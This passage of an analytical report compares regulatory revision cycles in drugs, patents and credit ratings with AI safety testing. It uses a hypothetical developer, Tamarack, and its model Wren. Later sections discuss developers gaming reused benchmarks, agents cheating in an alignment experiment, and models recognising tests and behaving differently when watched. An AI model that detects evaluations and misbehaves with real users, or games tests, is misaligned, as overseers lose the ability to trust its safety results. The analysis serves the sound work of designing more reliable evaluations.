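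*Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer et al., 2015) found a similar gap for applications from 2008 to 2012. More than 80% of companies that followed the advice succeeded, compared with about 40% of those that did not.

Such a gap could arise even if the advice had no effect. Suppose 60 well-prepared companies each have a 90% chance of approval and 40 poorly prepared ones each have a 40% chance, whether or not they follow the advice. If 50 of the well-prepared companies follow it but only 10 of the others do, then on average 82% of the companies that follow the advice will be approved, against 53% of those that don't.

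Companies with weak drugs may also have a reason not to follow the advice. If the agency recommends comparing the drug with the best existing treatment, a company that expects its drug to lose may prefer to compare it with a placebo. The study would then record a company that ignored the advice and failed, although the drug would have failed even if the company had followed it.

The higher success rate may also come partly from a softer review, because the committee that adopts the advice also assesses the finished application and may be reluctant to criticise a trial it helped to design. Regnstrom and colleagues found that merely asking for advice made no clear difference, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which any contact with the agency wins favour. Their finding does not rule out leniency towards companies that followed the advice.

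### Better products or softer review

Soft reviews are easier to detect when examiners differ, because the same application could go to a strict examiner or a lenient one. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, studied about 10,000 US patent applications from January 2001. More experienced examiners cited less prior art and granted more patents, including more without a single rejection. The outcome therefore depended partly on which examiner got the application. But this comparison can't establish that experience makes examiners lenient, since strict examiners may leave the office sooner.

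In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners through a series of promotions, each of which reduced the time they had for an application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality. Applications do not suddenly improve when an examiner is promoted, so this is good evidence that review became less strict. The cause is less certain. Matcham and Schankerman point out that promotions also change an examiner's incentives, and that the study could not separate these from motivation or other demands on the examiner's time.

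Repeated filing seems to put more pressure on the patent office than on the individual examiner. Because the office can never permanently reject an application, it can reduce its backlog by granting patents to applicants who would otherwise keep refiling. Marco and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Frakes and Wasserman, which suggested that an office short of resources grants patents more readily in technologies where applicants refile most often. Frakes and Wasserman also found, in a 2013 study, that the office favoured the kinds of patents that would earn it the most in fees.

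A single examiner has less reason to give in. The office measures output in credits and gives an examiner two for granting a patent in the first round. Matcham and Schankerman estimated that, for a typical junior examiner in one technology group, the effort of another round on the same application is equivalent to only 0.05 credits. By then, the examiner has already done the first search, which is the most time-consuming part of the work.

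Of all these studies, Matcham and Schankerman's comes closest to separating better products from softer review, because it measures the claims separately from the examiners' decisions. The claims in patents were much further from earlier inventions than those in the applications, whereas the distances would have been about the same if examiners had merely given in. The result still depends on a text measure of distance, which clever rewording might inflate, and on a standard drawn from the examiners' own decisions, which would be too low if all of them were too lenient.

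Matcham and Schankerman's model suggests that the quality of review depends heavily on how conscientious the examiners are. When they simulated an office whose examiners had 15% of their estimated motivation to avoid undeserved grants, the share of patents with an invalid claim rose from 19% to 89%. Reducing the examiners' credits made almost no difference.

They also simulated a limit on the number of rounds, and a fee for each extra one.

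| Rule | Inventors who do not apply | Average padding | Patents with an invalid claim | Abandoned applications with a valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.3% | 8.0% | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| $50,000 for each extra round | 12.2% | 5.9% | 17.7% | 39.8% |
| Three rounds | 27.2% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 49.2% |
| Two rounds | 51.1% | 0.8% | 11.9% | 56.1% |
| One round | 79.6% | −2.3% | 0.5% | 91.7% |

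Even the large fee has little effect on the share of bad patents, because many patents are worth far more than $50,000 to their owners. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a fee deterred cosmetic changes only if it was large compared with the money at stake. Limiting applicants to one round works much better. They then claim slightly less than their inventions justify, and hardly any patents contain an invalid claim. Matcham and Schankerman estimated that a one-round limit would reduce the net social cost of patent screening by 45%.

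Much of that gain comes from inventors who stop applying. They can still sell their products without a patent, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without FDA approval. Under voluntary AI testing, a developer that disliked a one-round limit could skip the test and release its model anyway. The limit might therefore reduce the number of flawed models that pass but increase the number that nobody outside the company has tested.

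## What records show about revision under commercial pressure

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged loans into bonds usually could not sell them without the right credit ratings. Like drug companies waiting for approval, these banks resemble an AI developer with a launch date more closely than most patent applicants do.

Commercial pressure can cause three problems. It can lead the developer to make a cosmetic change, which is less work than a real fix, if that change is likely enough to pass. It can lead the reviewer to relax its standard, and it gives the developer a reason to keep outsiders from learning what the reviewer found. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, a test withheld from the developer is little use if the reviewer is willing to overlook the result.

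### How banks obtained top ratings

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a fund that borrows money to buy loans or bonds and repays its lenders from the income. It borrows in layers called tranches. The top tranche has first claim on the income, so its owners lose money only after losses have wiped out the tranches below. A rating agency grades each tranche, and AAA is the best grade.

Suppose a CDO owns $100 million of loans, and the agency's model estimates losses of at most 30% in a disaster rare enough to match its AAA standard. The model then supports an AAA rating for the top $70 million. The bank wants this tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept a lower interest rate on AAA debt.

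*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how banks got ratings for their CDOs. Before the sale, a bank could change almost everything about the deal, including the size of each tranche and the order of payment. It had free access to the agencies' software, so it often knew the probable result before it asked for a rating. It then sent an agency the terms, and the two could go back and forth over the assumptions. The agency issued preliminary ratings, often before the CDO had bought all its assets. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and possibly use another agency's rating.

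The sale normally depended on minimum ratings from named agencies, so a bank whose ratings fell short had to change something. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, who said that banks paid only if they got the rating they wanted, and otherwise they could tweak the numbers or try a competing agency.

This was a staged review with repeated revision rounds and hardly any held-back tests. Some revisions were real repairs, since a smaller top tranche or safer loans would protect investors better. But a bank with the software could search for the cheapest set of loans that would still pass. According to WilmerHale's *The New Rules for Credit Rating Agencies*, economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, saw a potential for conflicts of interest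 because the bank could choose the agency and adjust the deal to get the rating, and because a few firms arranged most of the deals.

### The gap between the model and the rating

Griffin and Tang obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the three major agencies, covering 1997 to 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share of the debt that the agency's model supported at AAA with the share the agency rated AAA, and called the difference the adjustment.

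| CDOs | AAA share under the model | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the lowest share under the model | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the highest share under the model | About 85% | 85.3% |

If the banks had revised their deals until they met the model's requirements, the two shares would have matched. The 12-point gap therefore reflects the agency's judgement more than the banks' revisions. The weakest deals received the largest favourable adjustments, and the average adjustment grew to 18 points in 2007, the last year of the boom.

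Griffin and Tang tested whether the adjustments had an innocent explanation. Agencies say that they consider factors outside the model, such as the manager's experience, insurance and emergency sources of cash, but these explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments. The study could not rule out some factor missing from its data. But if the adjustments had reflected real knowledge about a deal, deals with large adjustments should have held up better, and they did worse. By the study's most cautious estimate for the whole sample, which controls for the type of CDO and its year of issue, an adjustment 10 points larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about a fifth.

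The agency also departed from its published standard for the risk of default. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only its AA standard, one full grade lower. New deals then began to meet the AAA standard, but the agency kept using the looser one for old deals. Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, three grades lower, if the agency had followed both its model and its published standard.

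By the end of July 2009, only 37% of the AAA ratings in this sample were unchanged, and 31% had fallen to CC, close to the bottom of the scale. These figures don't measure how inflated the original ratings were, because the housing collapse would have hurt many honestly rated deals too. The link between larger adjustments and worse downgrades is better evidence of inflation.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, isolated the pressure on the reviewer more cleanly by comparing two departments of the same agency that had different financial incentives. The ratings division, which graded new deals, made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterwards. Changes in the assets, long gaps between the two reports and the collapse of the market in 2007 did not explain the difference.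 The deals with the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to lose their grades later. About a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed the key criteria under the surveillance department's procedures. Investors did not demand higher interest on these deals, so they seem to have been unaware of the problem.

### Ratings shopping

Ratings can be too generous even if every agency is honest. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, a bond issuer can look at several ratings and publish only the best one, a practice called ratings shopping. Suppose a bond deserves 70 points, and each agency is equally likely to give it 60 or 80. A single agency's ratings average 70. An issuer that sees two ratings can publish an 80 three times out of four, so its published ratings average 75. With three agencies to choose from, the average rises to 77.5, so competition among reviewers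 makes the bias worse.

The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If each gave either 69 or 71, choosing the better of two ratings would add only half a point. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why the problem appeared so late, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They argue that newer bonds were much more complex, so honest ratings differed enough to make shopping worthwhile. They also considered having investors commission the ratings, which would reduce the bias, but they warn that this could make the market for information collapse.

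The evidence that banks shopped for CDO ratings is weaker than the evidence that an agency relaxed its standards. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. One would expect this if banks had discarded less favourable second opinions, but Benmelech and Dlugosz called the evidence only suggestive. Griffin and Tang, whose data run to 2009, found that the number of agencies made no clear difference once they controlled for the year of issue. Ratings shopping and relaxed standards are also hard to separate, because an agency that fears losing a deal may relax its assumptions, and then the bank has no need to go elsewhere.

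### What regulators changed

The SEC responded with new rules in 2009. If an agency relies heavily on a model to rate this kind of debt, it must now record why a final rating differs materially from the model's result. SEC rules also bar the people who decide ratings from taking part in fee discussions and from accepting gifts, apart from minor items worth up to $25 at a business meeting. Agencies had to publish the histories of a random tenth of their issuer-paid ratings in each large class, so that outsiders could compare the agencies' records.

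Another rule prohibits an agency from advising on the design of a deal that it rates. The SEC was concerned that agencies were "in effect, rating their own work", according to Mondaq (2009). It acknowledged that it may be hard to tell feedback from a recommendation. An agency may presumably report that a tranche does not qualify for a AAA rating, but a bank can learn almost as much from a series of such answers as from direct advice.

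Two further measures were meant to give outsiders more information. From June 2010, a bank that hired one agency had to give other agencies access to the same information so that they could issue their own ratings (Mondaq, 2010). The SEC also proposed that issuers disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained and any final ratings they had not used, according to *SEC Amends Rules Related to Credit Rating Agencies* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009). This disclosure would reveal when issuers had shopped for ratings, but it would not address cases where an agency had already relaxed its standard.

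AI developers can likewise run public safety tests on their own models, adjust the models until they pass, and choose which outside evaluators to invite. The rule about recording departures from a model would transfer easily. If a finding is serious under an institute's written criteria but is rated moderate in the final report, the institute could record who changed the rating and why. The ban on advice would be a poor rule for AI, because it would slow repairs by preventing an institute from suggesting, for example, that a developer retrain a classifier.

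A rating is also easier to skew than some AI findings, because it is a forecast that may take years to prove wrong. Anyone with access to Wren can check whether a given prompt still gets past its classifier, though Tamarack and the institute could disagree about how much the jailbreak matters.

### What drug companies announced after a refusal

The FDA's refusal letters show the effect of controlling information more clearly than credit ratings do. After a refusal, a company can still influence what investors, doctors and patients hear about the reasons for it.

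According to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015), the FDA used to treat its complete response letters, which decline to approve a drug application, as secret, so outsiders generally had only the company's press release. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues were FDA researchers and could read both. For *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), they took all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013, split the letters and press releases into separate statements, and checked which ones matched.

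| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial for safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The company issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 it issued one that matched nothing in the letter.

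The 14% figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a press release isn't expected to repeat every detail of a long technical letter. The omissions about new trials and deaths are harder to excuse, because a new trial can delay a drug for years, which matters to investors, and a higher death rate matters to anyone considering joining another study of the drug.

A breakdown of the same data in Pink Sheet (2015), a trade publication, offers little evidence that companies are more open about flaws they can fix. Companies had announced at least one of the FDA's points for 17 of the 25 drugs that later won approval (68%) and for 20 of the other 36 (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

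Companies disclosed even less about refusals that come earlier in the process, when the FDA decides that an application is not complete enough to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that applicants had disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and only 5% of the reasons in them. Most of the reasons concerned scientific problems rather than missing paperwork.

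This evidence doesn't show that companies fixed the flaws poorly or that FDA reviewers were lenient. A company can hide a serious flaw from investors and still fix it properly before resubmitting, because the FDA knows about the flaw and can reject the drug again.

An AI institute without that power has to rely much more on publicity. In the earlier calculation, which assumed that the reviewer published every failure, Tamarack preferred a real repair only if bad publicity would cost it at least $4.4 million. If outsiders heard about only one failure in seven, as with the deaths in the FDA letters, the publicity would have to cost at least $31 million.

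### The publication of refusal letters

In 2015, Lurie saw three ways to close the gap, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Companies could publish the letters or write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, which would probably require changing its regulations.

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its refusal letters, releasing more than 200 for drugs and biological products that it had since approved. It justified the release partly by citing the 2015 study, and added that companies often misrepresent the reasons for a refusal. But the study measured omissions, which are easier to prove than misrepresentation. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of these letters were already available in the files the FDA publishes when it approves a product.

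The next release, in September, was more important because it contained 89 letters about applications that were pending or had been withdrawn by the companies. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never had access to such letters before. Without them, outsiders could read about flaws mainly in cases where the company had eventually satisfied the FDA. The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly, with company names but without trade secrets or other confidential commercial information.

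Europe was already quicker to publish. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter, the European Medicines Agency publishes questions and answers about a refusal on the Friday after its committee meets, and full documents two weeks after the European Commission's final decision.

Publishing a regulator's letter quickly changes the company's position during the revision, because customers and investors can compare the company's account with the regulator's. It may also lead the company to argue harder about the letter's wording. Publication is more difficult for AI because a description of Wren's thriller jailbreak would help people use it, whereas a drug company's rivals can't do much harm with the news that a trial had too few patients. An institute could publish the type of flaw and its seriousness immediately, and withhold the prompts until Tamarack had fixed the classifier.

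### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing the application, and a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses one. Even so, a reviewer with unanswered questions and two weeks left may settle for weaker answers.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that review deadlines had concentrated drug approvals in the weeks before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe warning on the label. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates were very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval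 for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA immediately disputed the result, saying it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. This complicates the comparison, because drugs approved at other times may be unusual. Some may have been so clearly good that the reviewers finished early, while others may have gone through an extra round of revision that gave the company time to fix a flaw.

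In 2012, Carpenter and three other researchers again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. They suggested that deadlines may cut short the agency's final deliberations. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticised the study for leaving out obvious confounding factors and for several clear errors in its data. When they corrected the data and added controls, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

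The dispute leaves the claim about drug safety unproven. With so few withdrawals, a real but moderate effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners is more convincing evidence that having less time makes review less strict.

Even if the association were solid, it would not show who had hurried. The FDA's staff may have read the last data too quickly, or the company may have hastily changed its manufacturing plans or label in the final weeks, when the FDA was trying to settle the remaining easy problems. Control over information is a less likely cause, because the study counted withdrawals and warnings that became public after approval.

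In voluntary AI testing, an institute cannot delay a model's launch the way the FDA can delay a drug's by issuing a complete response letter. The developer can release the model when the testing period ends, or earlier than planned because of competition. A longer testing period would help only if the developer had to wait for the result.

### Who pays the reviewer

The two industries also pay for review in different ways, and AI testing includes arrangements that resemble neither.

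| Reviewer | Who pays? | Does payment depend on the result? | Can the developer avoid this reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency before 2008 | The issuer | Largely, since a bank could leave for a small fee | Yes, by using another agency |
| FDA | Drug companies and taxpayers | No | Not if it wants to sell the drug in the United States |
| Government AI institute | Taxpayers | No | Usually, where testing is voluntary |
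| Private AI evaluator | Varies | A company can decline to use the evaluator again | Yes |

A drug company pays the FDA's fee whether or not its drug is approved, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. The fees may have led to faster decisions, which is a milder form of influence than a bank had when it could withhold most of a credit rating agency's payment.

Government AI institutes have no fee to lose, so the pressure that Griffin and Tang found inside a rating agency should be weaker there. But under a voluntary arrangement, an institute needs the developer's permission to test the next model. If Tamarack can withhold the version of Wren without safeguards, or offer it one week before launch instead of six, the institute has a reason to avoid offending the company. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an institute that lost access to one of them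 would lose a large part of its work. The SEC's economists worried about the same kind of concentration among the firms that arranged bond deals.

Private evaluators are more like the rating agencies, especially if the developer chooses them, pays them and decides what to publish. A public body could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on every frontier developer. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work, but they could still give evaluators too little time or access unless the law required them to cooperate.

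## What experiments show about reusing a safety test

A reused test can mislead even an honest reviewer who is under no commercial pressure. Once a developer has revised a model in response to the test's results, the model's next score partly reflects what the developer has learned about the test.

Repeated testing can improve a developer's score even if the developer learns nothing from the results. Suppose the testing institute has forty jailbreak prompts, and Wren would fail on 35% of all such prompts. Its score on any particular forty depends partly on luck, and typically varies by about 7.5 percentage points. Tamarack submits ten versions of Wren that are equally unsafe but fail on different prompts, independently and by chance. On average, the best of the ten will fail about nine prompts instead of fourteen, so Tamarack will seem to have cut the failure rate by a third. On forty new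 prompts, that version would fail about fourteen.

Machine-learning researchers guard against false progress with a holdout set, data they keep out of training and use only to check the result. The first score on a holdout set is reliable because nothing about the model depends on that data yet. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how quickly later scores can lose this reliability. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, and gave each one 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin flip, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time.

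A simulated analyst then looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label, and kept those that correlated with it in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets. A classifier combining the best 500 scored over 63% on both sets. Checking each attribute against the holdout was honest and sensible, but the analyst used the same holdout to score the final classifier, so the chance correlations that had helped select the attributes also raised the score.

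### Limiting what each answer reveals

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which puts a program between the analyst and the data. The program compares the analyst's score on the training data with the score on the holdout. If the two are close (within about four percentage points in the experiment), it repeats the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are further apart, it gives the holdout score with random noise added. It can make only a fixed number of these corrections, and it stops answering when they run out. In the coin-flip experiment, this prevented the false 63% score. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

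A related method gives only yes-or-no answers. Suppose the holdout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unusual enough to give a misleading result for any one model chosen in advance. Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of models the analyst might go on to test, so after three answers the chance is at most 8 in 1,000. An exact score on forty prompts has 41 possible values, so three scores allow almost 69,000 combinations. The calculated limit then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and few developers would extract so much from three scores, but a reviewer still reveals far more with a number than with "pass" or "fail".

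*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a rule for machine-learning competitions, in which contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule reports a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. The table applies the rule to six invented versions of Wren, with a margin of five percentage points.

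| Version | Failure rate on the test | Rate needed for a new score | Rate Tamarack sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | Any | 35% |
| 2 | 32% | Below 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 37% | Below 30% | 35% |
| 4 | 29% | Below 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 26% | Below 25% | 30% |
| 6 | 24% | Below 25% | 25% |

Tamarack can't tell that version 2 did slightly better than version 1, or that version 3 did worse, so it can't build on small differences that may be due to luck. But if version 5 was a real improvement, Tamarack may discard it.

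On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that a determined contestant can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it rises tenfold between 100 submissions and 10,000. Blum and Hardt proved a limit on the Ladder's error that depends on the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, and rises by only about a quarter over the same range. They also attacked both kinds of leaderboard by submitting random guesses and combining the lucky ones. This soon produced a large false improvement on the ordinary leaderboard and a small one on the Ladder.

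The rule is weaker if one contestant can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A developer that submits ten versions of a model as separate products would have the same advantage.

### A contest with little overfitting

Reuse does not always do much harm. Blum and Hardt also examined a real contest on the competition website Kaggle, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 test items for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 others for the final ranking. The leading entries generally scored slightly better on the final items than on the public ones, a difference that luck could explain. They should have scored worse if the teams had fitted their entries to the public items. When Blum and Hardt recalculated the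 rankings with the Ladder, only a few places near the top changed.

They suggest that contestants often follow something like the Ladder on their own, using the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit. The size of the test probably mattered too. A failure rate measured on 3,600 prompts typically varies by less than one percentage point, so contestants can gain little by exploiting luck, but a rate measured on the institute's forty prompts varies much more. One contest can't establish that reuse is generally safe, but it shows that the mathematical worst case need not happen when participants are simply trying to do well.

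### Private tests of many versions

AI companies have more to gain from a high score than most contestants. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, and the rankings are very influential in the industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately without having to publish all the scores. Among the versions tested privately between January and March 2025, they found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

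To measure the advantage, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference, but a company that kept only the better score would have gained several places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed, so choosing among them could also have found a better model.

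The study discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site. The experiment with identical models is still convincing because the two copies could not differ in quality. However, it measured which answers users prefer and did not directly test safety.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. The SEC proposed a similar remedy for ratings shopping. A testing institute could likewise report how many versions of Wren it had tested and how each one performed, but it would not know about versions that Tamarack had tested privately and discarded before its first submission.

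### Choosing a model and training one

Developers use test results both to choose among models and to guide how they train them. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on AI testing, describes developers basing decisions about training data, technical settings and which version to ship on benchmark scores. MacDermott (2025) argued in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that using a test to choose among models is much safer than training on it.

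A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, but only one in ten produces an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains a new one from another idea, the model that finally passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

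Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass the test, and that a slight change is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass. Training will probably find that change, so almost every model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned remains about 10%. MacDermott offers this second figure as an intuition, because nobody can be sure how the extra training would affect a model. He compares the two cases to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works well on people who don't expect it, but if a poster announces the sentence and a £1 million prize, anyone can look up the translation.

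The 50% does not fall as the developer discards more models, because the developer replaces each failed model with a new, independent attempt. In the earlier calculation, extra tries let more flawed products through because developers kept resubmitting the same ones. It therefore matters to a reviewer whether a revised model is a new attempt or a patched version of the old one. Retraining Wren's classifier from scratch with a different method is closer to MacDermott's first case, and adjusting it until the fourteen failed prompts no longer work is closer to the second.

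MacDermott acknowledges that real development falls somewhere between the two, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. The benefit of choosing also depends on how well the test distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, choosing a model that passes raises the chance that it is aligned to only about 2%. One reader objected that training ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case discarding one and trying another may achieve nothing.

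A direct reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputed the sharp division between training and checking. Ordinary training already rewards many things loosely connected with alignment, and the reply argued that some checks are better used in training and others held in reserve. This approach suits a staged review, in which Tamarack could train on its own safety tests and the prompts it receives from the institute, provided the institute keeps different tests for the decision.

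The largest experiment since then gives some support to guided choice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them, seeing the scores and trying again. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks were used for scoring, but they never saw the test questions and could not train on benchmark data.

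The final score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, so an agent's method had to make progress on all of them to score above zero. For example, a method that closed half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its arithmetic mean would be 33%.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never knew about. The improvement mostly carried over to simulated conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the result did not generalise when the agents worked towards a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. They also warn that the best of about 150 scores is biased upwards, for the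 same reason as the score of the best of Tamarack's ten versions.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a simpler simulation. When new variants kept arising, stronger selection on an alignment test slightly lowered the models' true value. The simulation is too abstract to outweigh an experiment on real language models, but it suggests that repeated selection can also drift towards whatever the test misses.

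### Models that recognise a test

A revised model may also pass because it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently from how it would with real users. This problem has no parallel in a drug trial. New questions won't prevent it if the model can detect that they are test questions.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers, two of whom work at UK AISI, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each model one transcript at a time and asked up to five questions about where it had come from. Their score is roughly the chance that a model will rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that found scores up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for transcripts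 in which the AI used tools to carry out tasks.

| Models | Ability to tell tests from real use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, oldest to newest | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI, oldest to newest | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google, older and newer | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest model from each of the three companies did best, and all three have since released more capable models. The figures don't measure how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on that frequency, as long as the models answer honestly. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic, and the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected the answers.

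Some models mention being tested without being asked about it. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of a test for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training of a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Counting how often models mention being tested probably understates how often they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined internally represented the difference between tests and ordinary use. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. The paper also reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to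 assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and several studies that Li and colleagues cite found that altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. Suppose Wren misbehaves in 10% of real tasks of some kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the institute sees misbehaviour in 2% of them. If that figure falls to 1% after a revision, Tamarack may have halved the misbehaviour, or Wren may now recognise 90% of tests and behave as badly as before with real users.

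Test recognition is most serious when the institute wants to know how Wren would behave if it thought nobody was watching. It is less of a concern when the institute checks whether a disguised question gets past a classifier, which is usually a much simpler system than Wren. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers say, partly because models probably recognise them. Since many tests share this weakness, passing several of them adds less assurance than it seems to.

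Before and after each revision, a reviewer can at least measure how well the model recognises tests, which Li and colleagues recommend doing alongside safety tests in general. If Wren's misbehaviour halves while its ability to spot tests stays the same, the revision is more likely to have fixed the problem. If both change, the institute needs tests that look more like ordinary use.

### The cost of a better test

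The simplest protection is for the institute to reveal less about the score. It could adapt the reusable holdout by asking Tamarack for its own failure rate. If the institute's result is close to that rate, it would say only that they are close. Otherwise, it would give Tamarack its figure. Tamarack would then have a reason to run good tests of its own.

But "not yet" does little to help an engineer make a real repair. The institute can keep its scores vague and still be specific about what caused the failures. It could share the prompts that made the model fail, stop using them for scoring, and test the next version on new ones.

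Writing new prompts takes time and expertise, especially when they concern dangerous biology. Splitting the existing forty into two sets of twenty would take less work, but the results would be less precise, because luck would typically shift them by about 11 percentage points instead of 7.5. New prompts may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so the institute would have to run both the old and new versions of Wren on them to find out whether it has improved. That adds work just when Tamarack wants an answer.

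*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines both the benefits and costs of secrecy, using a mathematical model of a developer that trains for whatever it expects the reviewer to test. If the reviewer always uses the same published tasks, the developer concentrates on those, but if the reviewer draws tasks at random from a private list, the developer does best by improving on everything that might come up, even tasks the reviewer has never thought of.

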